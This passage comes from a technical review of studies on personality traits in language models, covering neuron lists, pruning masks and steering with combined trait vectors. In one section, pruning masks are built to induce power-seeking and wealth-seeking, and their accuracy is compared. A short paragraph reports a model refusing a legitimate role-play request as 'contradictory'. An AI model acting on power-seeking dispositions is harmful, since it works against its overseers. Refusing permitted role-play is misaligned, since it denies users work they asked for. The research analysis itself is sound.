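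Steering gives some evidence that one list of neurons works in many situations. Wei and colleagues' method, IRIS, compares a new question with the 30 topics and gives more weight to neurons from similar ones. On Deng and colleagues' benchmark, it averaged 9.59, compared with 9.43 for NPTI's fixed lists. The average rose only because openness rose from 8.50 to 9.63. Extraversion rose from 9.86 to 9.90, and agreeableness and conscientiousness fell slightly. On a new benchmark that covered all 30 topics equally, IRIS averaged 9.26 and NPTI 9.09.

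IRIS may not have matched situations very well either. Wei and colleagues compared its choices with those of a separate topic classifier. On Deng and colleagues' benchmark, IRIS's top two topics included the classifier's topic between 6% and 21% of the time, depending on the trait, compared with about 7% expected from random guessing.

IRIS also silences fewer neurons for the opposite pole. It gives the topics weights that add up to 1 and, at its usual setting, silences neurons only from topics with a weight above 0.10, so at most nine topics can qualify. When Wei and colleagues varied this threshold for agreeableness, silencing the most neurons didn't give the highest score, and the text became more fluent as they silenced fewer. This suggests that making a model agreeable doesn't require silencing every neuron on the disagreeable list. However, they raised the agreeable neurons in every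 case, so the results don't show what silencing does alone.

The 30 sets of lists could also show whether any neurons favour opposite poles in different topics. NPTI's rule keeps the extraversion and introversion lists separate within a topic, but a neuron could be on the extraversion list for travel and the introversion list for work. If each list had 1,000 neurons, and the extraversion lists for travel and work shared 600, finding only two neurons that switched poles between the topics would be good evidence that the neurons consistently favour one pole. We would still need neutral responses to the same questions to find neurons like B in the first table, which fire more often for both poles than for neutral responses.

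## Do opposing traits use different weights?

A neuron has thousands of weights, so two traits that use the same neurons could still depend on different weights. Ye and colleagues looked for such weights by pruning, which means setting some of a model's weights to zero. For each personality, they made a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which weights to keep. They call the remaining weights a subnetwork.

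They made masks for Myers-Briggs types and for behaviours that concern AI safety researchers, such as power-seeking and wealth-seeking. They conclude that language models already contain specialised subnetworks for different personalities. But their masks for opposing Myers-Briggs poles were almost identical, except when they used a method that forces the masks to differ.

### Making a mask

To make a mask, Ye and colleagues ran 128 sentences in the target personality through the model and recorded the average size of every input to every layer, ignoring its sign. They then scored each weight:

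score = |weight| × average |input|

A weight matrix has one row for each output. At 60% sparsity, the method keeps the 40% of weights with the highest scores in each row and sets the rest to zero. It prunes the attention and feed-forward layers, but not the layers that turn tokens into vectors or predict the next token. It requires no training and keeps the original weights in storage, so changing personality only requires changing the masks that specify which weights to use.

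Here is a made-up row of five weights, from which each mask keeps two.

| Weight | Average input, introverted | Score | Average input, extraverted | Score | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Both |
| −0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | Introversion |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | Neither |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Neither |
| −0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | Extraversion |

The score ignores signs, so an input that averages 2 when the model is introverted and −2 when it is extraverted counts the same for both traits. Two traits with exactly opposite activations would therefore get identical masks. Overlapping masks show only that the same inputs tend to be large for both traits, not that the model represents them in the same way.

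Ye and colleagues call this version Wanda, after the pruning method it comes from. A second version, Sparse, adapts the SparseGPT method and also accounts for how much each input varies.

### Nearly identical masks

In Llama 2 13B at 60% sparsity, the introversion and extraversion masks differed by 1.34%. The difference was 1.08% for thinking and feeling, 0.76% for judging and perceiving, and 0.75% for sensing and intuition.

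Ye and colleagues give no formula for these percentages. The most natural reading is the share of all weights that one mask keeps and the other removes. Out of 10,000 weights, each mask keeps 4,000. If the masks differ at 134 positions, 67 weights are only in the introversion mask and 67 are only in the extraversion mask, so:

in both masks: 4,000 − 67 = 3,933

in at least one mask: 4,000 + 67 = 4,067

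Jaccard overlap = 3,933 / 4,067 = 0.97

The overlap is similar under other readings of the 1.34% figure. It is still 0.97 if 1.34% is the share of each mask's own weights that the other lacks. It is about 0.94 if 1.34% of all weights are only in the introversion mask and another 1.34% are only in the extraversion mask.

The real masks overlap far more than two random masks would. With random masks, a weight has a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% chance of being in both and a 64% chance of being in at least one, so their overlap would be 0.16 / 0.64 = 0.25. However, random masks are a poor comparison, because every score includes the size of the weight, which is the same for both poles. A mask made from recipes would probably also overlap a lot with one made from introverted sentences.

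A second introversion mask, made from different introverted sentences, would be a better comparison. If two introversion masks also differed by about 1.3%, the choice of sentences could explain the whole difference between introversion and extraversion. Ye and colleagues don't report this comparison, and they used one random seed throughout. *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (2023) had already recommended trying several sets of text, because the choice of text can affect how well a pruned model performs.

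The differences were slightly larger in the feed-forward layers than in attention (1.44% versus 1.28% between introversion and extraversion). Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that personalities differ mainly in the feed-forward layers. But the gap is small, and without a second mask for the same pole, we can't tell whether feed-forward masks are just more sensitive to the choice of sentences.

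A difference of 1.34% is still about 170 million weights in a model with 13 billion. If masking is the only change to the model, any difference in behaviour between the introverted and extraverted versions must come from those weights. But they aren't necessarily the most important weights for either trait. A weight with a very high score for both poles is in both masks, so the weights that differ tend to be those close to the cut-off.

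### Forcing the masks apart

Ye and colleagues developed contrastive pruning to separate opposing personalities more sharply. In the Wanda version, a weight's score depends on how much its input differs between the poles, relative to how much that input varies:

score for seeking = |weight| × f((seeking average − rejecting average) / √(seeking variance + rejecting variance))

The function f can be ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. Suppose an input averages 3 for power-seeking text and 2 for power-rejecting text, with a variance of 0.5 in each. The standardised difference is (3 − 2) / √1 = 1, so a weight of −0.4 scores 0.4 for power-seeking. For power-rejecting, the difference is −1, so the score is zero. An input that averages 10 for both poles also gives a score of zero, even if both poles depend on it.

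The method then assigns the weights to separate masks. In Ye and colleagues' main description, each weight goes to the pole with the higher score. Their implementation notes describe a stricter procedure, in which they choose the weights for the seeking mask first and then exclude them from the rejecting mask. At 60% sparsity, the seeking mask contains the top 40% of weights in each row, so the rejecting mask must contain two-thirds of the remaining weights.

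Under this rule, the masks for any two traits would be disjoint, even if the traits were unrelated. Ye and colleagues write that their constraint "does not imply that the underlying activation distributions are non-overlapping", or that the whole subnetworks are orthogonal. They add that some overlap is unavoidable at 40% sparsity. Each mask keeps 60% of the weights, so at least 20% of the weights must be in both.

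The rejecting mask is also at a disadvantage because its weights are chosen second. If the two poles ranked every weight identically, the seeking mask would get the best weights and the rejecting mask the next best, and the two pruned models could behave differently for that reason alone. Choosing the rejecting mask's weights first would show how much of the difference depends on the order.

Ye and colleagues report a Jaccard overlap for only one pair, power-seeking and wealth-seeking, which they chose because the two are similar. The overlap was 0.40 with Wanda and 0.24 with Sparse, and contrastive pruning reduced these values to 0.18 and 0.16. They don't report the overlap between power-seeking and power-rejecting.

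These figures are hard to reconcile with the Myers-Briggs ones. If the sparsity was again 60%, two similar behaviours had an overlap of only 0.40, while opposite poles had about 0.97, and the Sparse masks overlapped slightly less than random masks would. The overlap expected by chance is k / (2 − k), where k is the share of weights kept. At 40% sparsity it would be 0.43, so even the Wanda masks would be below chance. Perhaps the calculation covered only the highest-scoring weights, but that is a guess.

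### What forced separation adds

Ye and colleagues tested the masks for power-seeking and wealth-seeking on questions with two responses, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite. They compared pruning with a prompt describing the behaviour, with retrieval (adding relevant examples to the prompt) and with fine-tuning, which changes the weights by further training. The table gives the accuracy of each method.

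| Method | Llama 2 13B, power | Llama 2 13B, wealth | Llama 3 8B, power | Llama 3 8B, wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 41.0% | 44.0% | 45.5% | 47.5% |
| Retrieval | 45.5% | 50.5% | 52.5% | 59.0% |
| Wanda | 51.5% | 54.5% | 57.0% | 64.0% |
| Sparse | 52.0% | 58.5% | 59.5% | 65.5% |
| Contrastive Wanda | 54.0% | 66.0% | 58.5% | 69.5% |
| Contrastive Sparse | 56.5% | 64.5% | 60.5% | 66.0% |
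| Fine-tuning | 64.0% | 71.0% | 69.5% | 71.5% |

Guessing between two responses would score 50% on average. Prompting scored lower than that, so an improvement over prompting isn't necessarily impressive. All the scores are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests the test had 200 questions. On a test that size, a model that guessed would score between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time. None of the pruning results for power-seeking in Llama 2 is clearly outside that range. The wealth-seeking results are much stronger.

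Contrastive pruning was better than plain pruning in all eight comparisons in the table, and in four more with Qwen2.5-14B. The average gain across the three models was 2.5 points for power-seeking and about 6 for wealth-seeking. Individual gains ranged from 0.5 to 11.5 points. Many are small enough to be noise, but noise alone would be unlikely to produce a gain in all twelve comparisons.

The accuracy gains from separating the masks don't seem to depend on the two behaviours being opposites. In Llama 3 8B, Ye and colleagues also separated the masks for power-seeking and wealth-seeking, which are similar behaviours. This raised accuracy by an average of 3.4 points, compared with 2.1 points for the opposing pairs. Separation may help because it removes weights that respond equally to many kinds of text, whichever second behaviour the researcher chooses.

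These comparisons are less certain because plain Wanda scored 64% on the wealth test in the comparison with wealth-rejecting but 56% in the comparison with power-seeking. Plain pruning uses text for only one behaviour, so its accuracy shouldn't depend on the second behaviour.

The results also give a single accuracy for each behaviour, so they don't show how well the power-rejecting mask worked. That mask gets the leftover weights, and if the model using them were merely incoherent, the two masks would still be disjoint, but only one would produce its trait.

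In Ye and colleagues' sample answers, contrastive pruning doesn't always have a stronger effect. When they asked whether profit is a company's most important goal, the plain Wanda model answered that it should be the primary goal, while the contrastive Wanda model gave the more moderate answer that it is one of the primary goals.

### Switches that failed

Ye and colleagues also tested whether a mask could change a model's Myers-Briggs type to a chosen one. At 60% sparsity, Wanda succeeded 43.75% of the time and Sparse 75%, which would be 7 and 12 of the 16 types. Wanda's success rate was higher at 40% sparsity, at 68.75%.

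In a typical failure, a mask for INFJ (introverted, intuitive, feeling, judging) produced INFP, which has perceiving instead of judging. The cosine similarity between the activations for these types was 0.969 at layer 25 and 0.988 at layer 39, near the end of the model. Another pair that failed, ISTJ and ESTJ, had similarities of 0.961 and 0.973 at the same layers.

Ye and colleagues attribute the failures to the small mask differences between sensing and intuition and between judging and perceiving. That could explain the confusion between INFP and INFJ, but not between ISTJ and ESTJ, which differ only in introversion and extraversion, the trait pair with the largest mask difference of the four.

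They don't give cosines for pairs that switched successfully, so we can't tell whether 0.97 is unusually high. Raw activations also have a large part in common whatever the text, as we saw with trait vectors. However, they do give cosines between two of the pruned models and the original: 0.441 for INFJ and 0.438 for INFP at layer 25. If the three activations have the same length, which we can set to 1, these are enough to compare the shifts that the two masks caused:

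cosine = (0.969 − 0.441 − 0.438 + 1) / √((2 − 2 × 0.441) × (2 − 2 × 0.438)) = 0.97

The same calculation at layer 39 also gives about 0.97. The judging and perceiving masks therefore moved the model in nearly the same direction, and the difference between them made up less than 2% of each shift's squared length. Some of the shared component may come from the three letters the types have in common, and some from losing 60% of the weights, which would happen with any mask.

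In a follow-up, Ye and colleagues pruned the feed-forward layers less, apparently to 30% sparsity. The success rate rose from 43.75% to 56.25%, and the mask difference for judging and perceiving rose from 0.76% to 0.89%. They attribute the higher success rate to the improved separation. But Wanda had already done better with less pruning, so the model may have switched types more often simply because it kept more of its weights.

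The scores of successful masks are uneven too. On each questionnaire item, the model must choose between two letters, and Ye and colleagues report the difference between the two totals. The original model favoured intuition over sensing by 4 points. The ENFJ mask reduced this lead to 1 and the INTJ mask to 3, although both types are intuitive. The INFP mask, however, moved all four scores in the intended direction, including one from 2 points in favour of extraversion to 9 in favour of introversion.

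### Restoring one layer at a time

Ye and colleagues applied the INFP mask to Llama 3 8B, whose usual type is ENFJ, to find out which parts of a mask matter. They then restored all the missing weights in one weight matrix at a time, leaving the rest of the model pruned. The table shows the number of answers for each letter.

| What they restored | Introverted–extraverted | Sensing–intuitive | Thinking–feeling | Perceiving–judging |
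|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12–2 | 4–16 | 3–17 | 15–4 |
| An attention matrix in layer 0 | 11–3 | 5–15 | 3–17 | 17–2 |
| A feed-forward matrix in layer 3 | 9–5 | 8–12 | 9–11 | 6–13 |
| A feed-forward matrix in layer 25 | 10–4 | 5–15 | 4–16 | 9–10 |

Restoring the matrix in layer 3 changed the type from perceiving to judging, and restoring the one in layer 25 left perceiving and judging almost equal. Restoring most attention matrices had little effect. Ye and colleagues conclude that some feed-forward layers are causally necessary for the INFP personality, though none is sufficient alone.

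This is stronger evidence than a correlation because restoring the weights changed the answers. But these were weights the INFP mask had removed, so the test shows that removing them helped produce the INFP answers, not that the weights still in the mask contain a perceiving or introverted personality.

Restoring layer 3 didn't simply return the scores to those of the original model either. In a separate experiment that mixed masks, an unpruned ENFJ model scored 5–9, 5–15, 8–12 and 9–10 on the four scales. If this was the same model, restoring layer 3 brought thinking and feeling almost back to their original scores. But perceiving fell to 6, well past its original 9, and sensing rose from 4 to 8, past its original 5. One possible reason is that the restored matrix was sending its output to pruned layers, a combination found in neither the original model nor the INFP subnetwork.

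Introversion changed the least. It fell from 12 to no lower than 9, compared with 5 in the unpruned model, so no single matrix in the table accounts for the whole difference. The table covers only three of the 224 matrices of this kind in Llama 3 8B, which has seven in each of its 32 layers. Repeating the test with an extraversion mask would show whether the two poles depend on removing weights from the same layers.

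### Finding a trait or damaging its opposite

A mask can make a model more introverted in at least two ways. It might keep the weights that introversion depends on, or remove weights that extraversion depends on, leaving introversion as the only option. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method partly in the second way, saying that the removed weights push the model towards other personalities. A questionnaire that gives either an I or an E can't distinguish between these explanations, because every lost extraverted answer becomes an introverted one.

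Pruning might also change a model's personality for reasons unrelated to the text used to make the mask. Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *ACE-Compression*. They used SparseGPT to remove 50% of the weights from the main layers of six models, choosing the weights with general instructions and answers instead of personality text. They then gave the models a test of sixteen personality types. The table shows the extraversion scores, out of 100.

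| Model | Original | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.0 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.3 | 46.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite-16B | 64.0 | 40.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.5 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.5 | 51.0 |

Five of the six models became less extraverted after pruning, and four of those ended up on the introverted side. Llama 3.1 70B was ENFJ in all 20 of its results before pruning, and afterwards half were ENFP and half were ISTP. An introversion mask could therefore seem to work partly because pruning tends to lower extraversion scores anyway.

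The test isn't very reliable, though. Even before pruning, the other five models split their 20 results evenly between two types. A damaged model that answers haphazardly will also score closer to 50, which could explain the fall from 94.5 to 51.0, but not the fall from 69.0 to 36.5. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) explains that SparseGPT normally adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones, but Ye and colleagues describe leaving the remaining weights unchanged.

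Compressing a model by rounding its weights may disturb personality less than removing half of them, because rounding keeps an approximate value for every weight. *When Personality Meets Quantization* tested 18 versions of six models with their weights rounded to 4 or 2 bits, and all 18 remained extraverted, like the originals.

General damage can't explain all of Ye and colleagues' results. If every mask pushed the model in the same direction regardless of the text, the sixteen masks would tend to produce the same few types, and Sparse couldn't have reached 75% of its targets. The researchers also asked pruned models to name their own type, and the model named the intended type in all eight published examples. Naming a type is easier than behaving like it, but random damage would rarely lead a model to name the right one.

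It is also hard to tell how much damage the masks did. Ye and colleagues found that Myers-Briggs masks reduced Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 37.8% to 36.2% at worst on a test of general knowledge, and from 67.5% to 65.3% on commonsense reasoning. Both tests have four options per question, so the original model scored only about 13 points above guessing on the knowledge test, and its score had little room to fall. Accuracy can also stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites research in which quantization changed between 5% and 13.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse, while overall accuracy fell by less than 2%.

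Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Ye and colleagues' experiments. In the closest follow-up, *Persona-Pruner*, Kim, Tack and colleagues (2026) learned their masks through training instead of calculating them from a formula. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only the choice of which feed-forward neurons to remove. Their ten personas were people such as a 44-year-old financial analyst, and each persona's description stayed in the prompt. A mask therefore only had to preserve the model's ability to play the character, whereas Ye and colleagues' masks had to create a personality by themselves.

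Kim and colleagues did include a version of the missing control. In Llama 3.2 3B, a judge gave the unpruned model 84.9 out of 100 for role-playing. With 25% of the feed-forward neurons removed, the score was 80.2 when the neurons were chosen using answers in the persona's voice, but 32.5 when they were chosen using ordinary answers to ordinary questions. Both pruned models had about the same accuracy on a test of physical commonsense, at 71% and 73%. The choice of neurons clearly mattered for role-playing, and general damage can't explain the difference.

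The masks also overlapped consistently across training runs. When Kim and colleagues repeated the training with another random seed, the Jaccard overlaps for all 45 pairs of personas had a correlation of 0.99 with the original ones. Personas with similar descriptions tended to have more similar masks (correlation 0.65). A single mask trained on all ten personas did worse on each one than that persona's own mask, although it had to cover all ten with the same number of neurons.

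The experiments didn't include opposing personalities, and it isn't obvious from the results how much their masks would overlap. Descriptions of introverts and extraverts have opposite meanings but are both about sociability, so their masks might overlap more than those of two unrelated characters.

The simplest control for Ye and colleagues' method is a random mask with the same sparsity. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* describes a similar comparison of random pruning with pruning by weight size and by activations. But randomly removing 60% of the weights would probably leave a model unable to write sensibly, so outperforming it would show little. A mask based only on weight size would be more informative, because it differs from Wanda only in that it ignores the text.

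Masks made from recipes or encyclopedia articles would show the effect of pruning with text that has no particular personality. Several such masks would be necessary because the damage from pruning depends on the text. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* compared calibration texts for Llama 3.1 8B at 60% sparsity, and the scores varied by 18.8 points with SparseGPT and 4.4 with Wanda. If masks made from recipes lowered extraversion as much as the introversion mask did, the introversion mask would not have located weights specific to introversion.

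The two existing masks also allow a test that does much less damage. By the calculation above, about 0.67% of the weights are only in the introversion mask, and another 0.67% are only in the extraversion mask. A researcher could remove just the introversion-only weights from the full model, prompt it to be introverted and then extraverted, and have a judge score each pole separately. If the model could no longer act introverted but was otherwise normal, those weights would be necessary for introversion and not for extraversion. If it could still act both ways, introversion would not depend on those weights. Removing the same number of weights with similar scores that are in both masks would show how much of any effect came from pruning alone.

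## Can a model express two opposing traits at once?

Most of the experiments so far bring out one pole at a time. To learn whether introversion and extraversion exclude each other in a model's writing, researchers have to try to bring out both in the same response. One way is to add both trait vectors at once. Ma and colleagues have a theorem about when this can work.

### A theorem about adding two traits

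The theorem assumes that trait scores are locally linear. Let u be a trait's vector, scaled to length 1. A small shift δ in the activation then changes the trait's score by:

change in score = k × (δ · u) + error

Here k is a positive constant. Apart from the error, only the part of the shift along the trait's own vector affects the trait's score. The error can grow with the square of the shift's length, and the assumption applies only up to some maximum length. Ma and colleagues also assume that adding a trait's whole vector brings that trait close to its maximum score, and that training a model to have the trait would shift its activations mainly along the same vector.

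They then add one trait's vector at full strength and the other trait's vector multiplied by λ. If the cosine between the vectors is zero or positive, a large enough λ makes both traits strong. If the cosine is negative, they call the traits contradictory, and no value of λ makes both strong, because at least one always falls short of its maximum by at least some fixed amount.

We can check this by ignoring the error. Suppose both vectors have length 1 and a cosine of c, and a score of 1 means full expression. Adding the first vector a times and the second b times gives:

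first trait's score = a + bc

second trait's score = b + ac

If the cosine c between the two trait vectors is −1, adding a times the first vector and b times the second gives scores of a − b and b − a. One score is always the negative of the other, so the traits exclude each other. If c is above −1, setting both a and b to 1/(1 + c) gives both traits a score of 1. For example, when c is −0.5, adding each vector twice gives each trait a score of 2 − 1 = 1.

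The theorem misses this solution because it fixes the first coefficient at 1. The first score is then 1 + λc, which falls as λ rises, and the second is λ + c, which rises. They meet at λ = 1, where both equal 1 + c, and any other λ makes one of them lower. The theorem is therefore right about the combinations it covers, but a negative cosine doesn't make joint expression impossible. It means that the model needs a longer push:

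length of the combined push = √(2 / (1 + c))

| Cosine | Best score for both traits with the first coefficient at 1 | Coefficient that gives both a score of 1 | Length of the combined push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| −0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 4.5 |
| −1 | 0 | None | None |

A model's ability to express two traits at once doesn't change abruptly when the cosine between their directions falls below zero. At a cosine of −0.1, both traits still reach 0.9, even with the first coefficient at 1. Two traits exclude each other completely only when their directions are exact opposites, at a cosine of −1.

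In practice the limit comes earlier, because scores stop being linear when the push is too long. The assumption allows four times as much error for a push of length 2 as for one of length 1, and 20 times as much for length 4.5. If scores stayed linear up to a length of 3, both traits could reach full expression at any cosine above 2/9 − 1, or about −0.78.

When Feng and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B with one vector at a time, questionnaire scores for most traits rose almost in proportion to the coefficient for values between −1 and 2, which gives some idea of the usable range. Their calm and careless vectors, with a cosine of −0.714, would need a combined push of length 2.6, somewhat longer than any they tested this way. People can be both calm and careless, so "contradictory" is a misleading name for traits whose vectors have a negative cosine. Hoppe and colleagues also describe how one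 vector can move the activations to a region where the next no longer works as intended, and the text gets worse.

Contrastive extraction, the method Ma and colleagues use, sets the cosine between the introversion and extraversion vectors to −1 by construction, so applying the theorem to vectors extracted this way can't settle anything about the two traits.

### What remains when the poles cancel

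Measuring each pole from neutral avoids that problem but has another. With t as the shared component and p as the difference, as before, the two vectors are t + p and t − p. Adding them in equal amounts cancels p and leaves 2t, which pushes the model along whatever the two poles share.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for how much the text is about social life and one for a single axis from introverted (negative) to extraverted (positive). The extraversion vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the introversion vector is (0.6, −0.8), so their cosine is −0.28. Multiplying each vector by 1.39 and adding them gives (1.67, 0). By the formulas above, both traits have a score of 1, but the value on the introversion-extraversion axis is zero and the model is only writing more about social life. The scores are misleading because the formulas count the topic as part of both traits.

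Suppose instead that the model has separate lively and quiet features, and the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their sum is (1, 1), which has both features at full strength, so the shared component contains both traits.

Steering with the sum of the two vectors could therefore help distinguish a single axis from two features. If a judge scores extraversion and introversion separately, neither score should rise if there is a single axis, and both should rise if there are two features, provided that both features can affect the same piece of text. No one seems to have published this test for the poles of a Big Five trait. In the largest study of combined steering, most of the trait pairs are not opposites.

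### Steering 171 pairs of traits

Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with every pair of 19 general traits, including optimism, sarcasm and the Big Five. They added both vectors at layer 20, each with a coefficient of 2.5, the highest they used for single traits. A judge scored each trait from 0 to 100, and they compared each score with the highest that trait had reached when steered alone.

| Outcome | Definition | Pairs |
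|---|---|---|
| Constructive | Both traits score at least 50, and neither falls more than 20 points | 64 |
| Dominant | One trait scores at least 50, and the other falls more than 20 points | 67 |
| Destructive | Both traits fall more than 20 points | 40 |

All 40 destructive outcomes came from the 120 pairs in which neither trait was a default, a trait the model already showed strongly without steering. The three pairs of two defaults were all constructive. Of the 48 pairs with one default, 26 were constructive and 22 were dominant. This makes sense because a default trait only has to persist under steering, while other traits need steering to appear at all.

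Destructive pairs had the highest average cosine, at 0.24, compared with 0.13 for constructive pairs and −0.02 for dominant ones. If opposition between vectors caused the failures, destructive pairs should have had the lowest. The destructive pairs that Zeng and colleagues name, which include angry with evil and evil with sarcastic, aren't opposites either. Destructive pairs may fail because similar vectors add up to a longer push. If all the vectors were equally long, a pair with a cosine of 0.24 would push the model 3.9 times as far as a single vector, compared with 3.5 times for a pair at −0.02. That difference is small, though, and averages can hide a lot of variation between pairs.

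Results for the pairs closest to being opposites, such as optimistic and somber or agreeable and impolite, would help answer this question. Zeng and colleagues chose some traits partly because they expected clashes, and give somber and humorous as an example, but they don't report results for any of these three pairs. The five pairs they do name are the two above, evil with sycophantic, and two constructive pairs, agreeable with conscientious and conscientious with loquacious.

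A trait can also lose more than 20 points and still be strong. If optimism fell from 95 to 70 and somberness from 90 to 60, the pair would fit the definitions of both "dominant" and "destructive", although a reader would probably notice both traits. If both traits fell from 60 to 45, the pair would fit none of the three definitions, even though every pair has a label.

The average scores suggest that some labels don't follow the definitions. Two scores of at least 50 must add up to at least 100, and the constructive pairs' scores added up to 106.1 on average. For the three pairs of defaults the average was 171.5, which leaves the other 61 with:

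(64 × 106.1 − 3 × 171.5) / 61 = 102.9

Nearly all of those pairs would need both scores just above 50. It seems more likely that some pairs with a score below 50 went into the constructive group. The 64 constructive outcomes therefore can't be read as 64 cases in which both traits were strong.

Averages also don't show whether any single response had both traits. If half the responses scored 100 for optimism and 0 for somberness, and the other half scored the reverse, both traits would average 50. Checking this requires both scores for each response.

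Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare their vectors with random ones of the same length. That comparison would show whether optimism fell because of the somber vector specifically or because adding any second vector of that length would have disrupted it. They also tried only one strength for each pair. As the calculations above show, a model that fails to express two traits together at one strength may express both at another, and a strength of 2.5 for both is more likely to be too high than too low.

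### Directions made for two traits together

Researchers can also look for a joint direction without assuming that it is the sum of two others. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, using eight "functions" based on Carl Jung's theory of personality: thinking, feeling, sensing and intuition, each in an introverted and an extraverted form. The theory has little support in modern psychology, and the researchers use it only as a set of labels. It is useful here because each function gets its own score, whereas Myers-Briggs makes people choose between thinking and feeling.

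The researchers had a large model write self-descriptions for more than 2,100 fictional characters. Three smaller models then played the characters and filled in a questionnaire. To find the direction for one function, the researchers took the ten characters who scored highest on it and the ten who scored lowest, and recorded activations while the model answered five open-ended questions as each character. The direction was the difference between the two groups' average activations. For a joint target, they added the scores for two functions, ranked the characters by the total and repeated the procedure.

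They then asked how much of each joint direction a mixture of the two single directions could reproduce. They chose the weights that left the shortest remainder:

joint direction = w₁ × first direction + w₂ × second direction + remainder

The joint direction has length 1, so a remainder of 0 means the two single directions explain it completely, and 1 means they explain none of it. Over twelve joint targets, the remainder averaged 0.38 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.35 in Qwen3 8B and 0.19 in Gemma 3 4B. Using directions for unrelated functions roughly doubled the remainder in each model.

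Zai and colleagues conclude that the single directions capture only part of each joint target. But a remainder of 0.38 is just 14% or so of the squared length, and some of it must be noise, because each direction depends on only 20 characters. Random error alone, if it were a third as long as the true direction, would leave a remainder of about 0.32. Extracting the same direction twice from different characters would show how large a remainder to expect from noise.

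Four of the twelve targets combine functions that Myers-Briggs treats as opposites, thinking with feeling or sensing with intuition. The table gives their remainders.

| Joint target | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introverted thinking and extraverted feeling | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Introverted feeling and extraverted thinking | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Introverted intuition and extraverted sensing | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
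| Introverted sensing and extraverted intuition | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Average of the other eight targets | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

Three of the four look much like the rest. The exception in every model is introverted sensing with extraverted intuition (roughly, relying on familiar experience while exploring new possibilities). In Gemma, the best mixture gives extraverted intuition a weight of −0.69, so the direction for having both functions points partly away from extraverted intuition.

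This could mean that the combination requires something that neither function has alone, but the way the researchers choose characters could also produce this result. If two scores tend to move in opposite directions, their total varies little between characters, and the characters with the highest totals may stand out for some other reason, such as agreeing with everything. The questionnaire gives statements in favour of a function a weight of 0.7 and statements against it 0.3, so a character that strongly agreed with every statement would score 70 out of 100 on all eight functions, and one that strongly disagreed with them all would score 30. The joint direction might then partly represent a habit of agreeing. Ranking characters by the lower of their two scores would better identify those with both functions, since scores of 95 and 55 have the same total as two scores of 75.

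Zai and colleagues steered with only one joint direction, for introverted thinking and extraverted intuition. They used Llama, the model that had responded most to steering for single functions. The vector changed both scores, but these two functions aren't opposites, and the unsteered model already scored 87.9 and 85.6 on them. Steering for single functions mostly lowered scores and never raised one by more than 10.8 points. Making a model show less of two traits is easier than making it show more of both, and a model can show neither of two traits even if they are perfect opposites.

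Without steering, Llama scored above 74 on all eight functions, including both members of every opposed pair. A forced choice between thinking and feeling would have hidden this. The high scores may be weak evidence about Llama's character, because a model that accepts praise and rejects criticism would score high on every function. The statements that raise a score tend to be flattering, such as "You feel responsible for ensuring everyone in a group feels included," while those that lower it describe people who become cold or harsh under stress.

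### Blending, alternating and changing with the situation

A response can combine opposing traits, such as introversion and extraversion, in several ways, which have different implications for how the model represents the traits. In a blend, both traits appear in the same sentence. A character invited to a party might reply, "I want a house full of people and a corner where nobody talks to me." In alternation, the traits appear in turn. The character might write a paragraph about how much fun the party will be, followed by one about wanting to stay in bed. The situation can also determine which trait appears, as with a character who is talkative with friends and silent at work.

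A model that represents two opposing traits on a single axis can alternate between them. If the activation is at 2 on the axis for the first hundred tokens and −2 for the next hundred, the first half of the response expresses one trait and the second half expresses the other. The average is zero, as it is for a response that stays neutral throughout, so researchers who average activations over a whole response can't tell the two apart. They would need to look at the activation at each token.

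A blend is better evidence of separate features, but it isn't conclusive. The sentence about the house full of people is more than a dozen tokens long, so the model could move along a single axis while writing it. Its two halves also concern different things, wanting company and wanting conversation. Opposites exclude each other only when they apply to the same thing, so the sentence may express one facet of extraversion strongly and another weakly without combining opposites. The clearest evidence would be a single token on which the features for both poles are active.

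The least demanding way for a model to express two opposing traits is to show them in different situations, and some systems rely on this. In Feng and colleagues' system, a model predicts before each reply how much to raise or lower each Big Five trait, on a scale from −2 to 2. The system multiplies each trait's vector by its predicted value, ignoring values between −0.5 and 0.5, and steers the reply with the sum. A character can therefore be outgoing in one turn and withdrawn in the next, but the system can't push it towards both in the same turn because each trait has only one value.

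One of their sample conversations nonetheless comes close to mixing the poles. An overworked food-truck owner is invited to weekly meetups with others in the trade. In the steered reply, he likes the idea but is too busy to commit. The reply alternates between interest and withdrawal from one sentence to the next rather than blending them. He withdraws because of stress, though, so the withdrawal isn't clearly introverted.

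A model may also fail to combine traits because it treats the combination as implausible. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) describes a model called HER-32B refusing to play an accountant with high neuroticism, low agreeableness and no education, calling the profile contradictory. Accountants usually need an education, but they can be anxious and disagreeable. The refusal reflects the model's assumptions about people and reveals little about whether its activations could contain both traits. Researchers testing introversion with extraversion should therefore count refusals separately from responses in which one trait suppresses the other.

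### One scale or two

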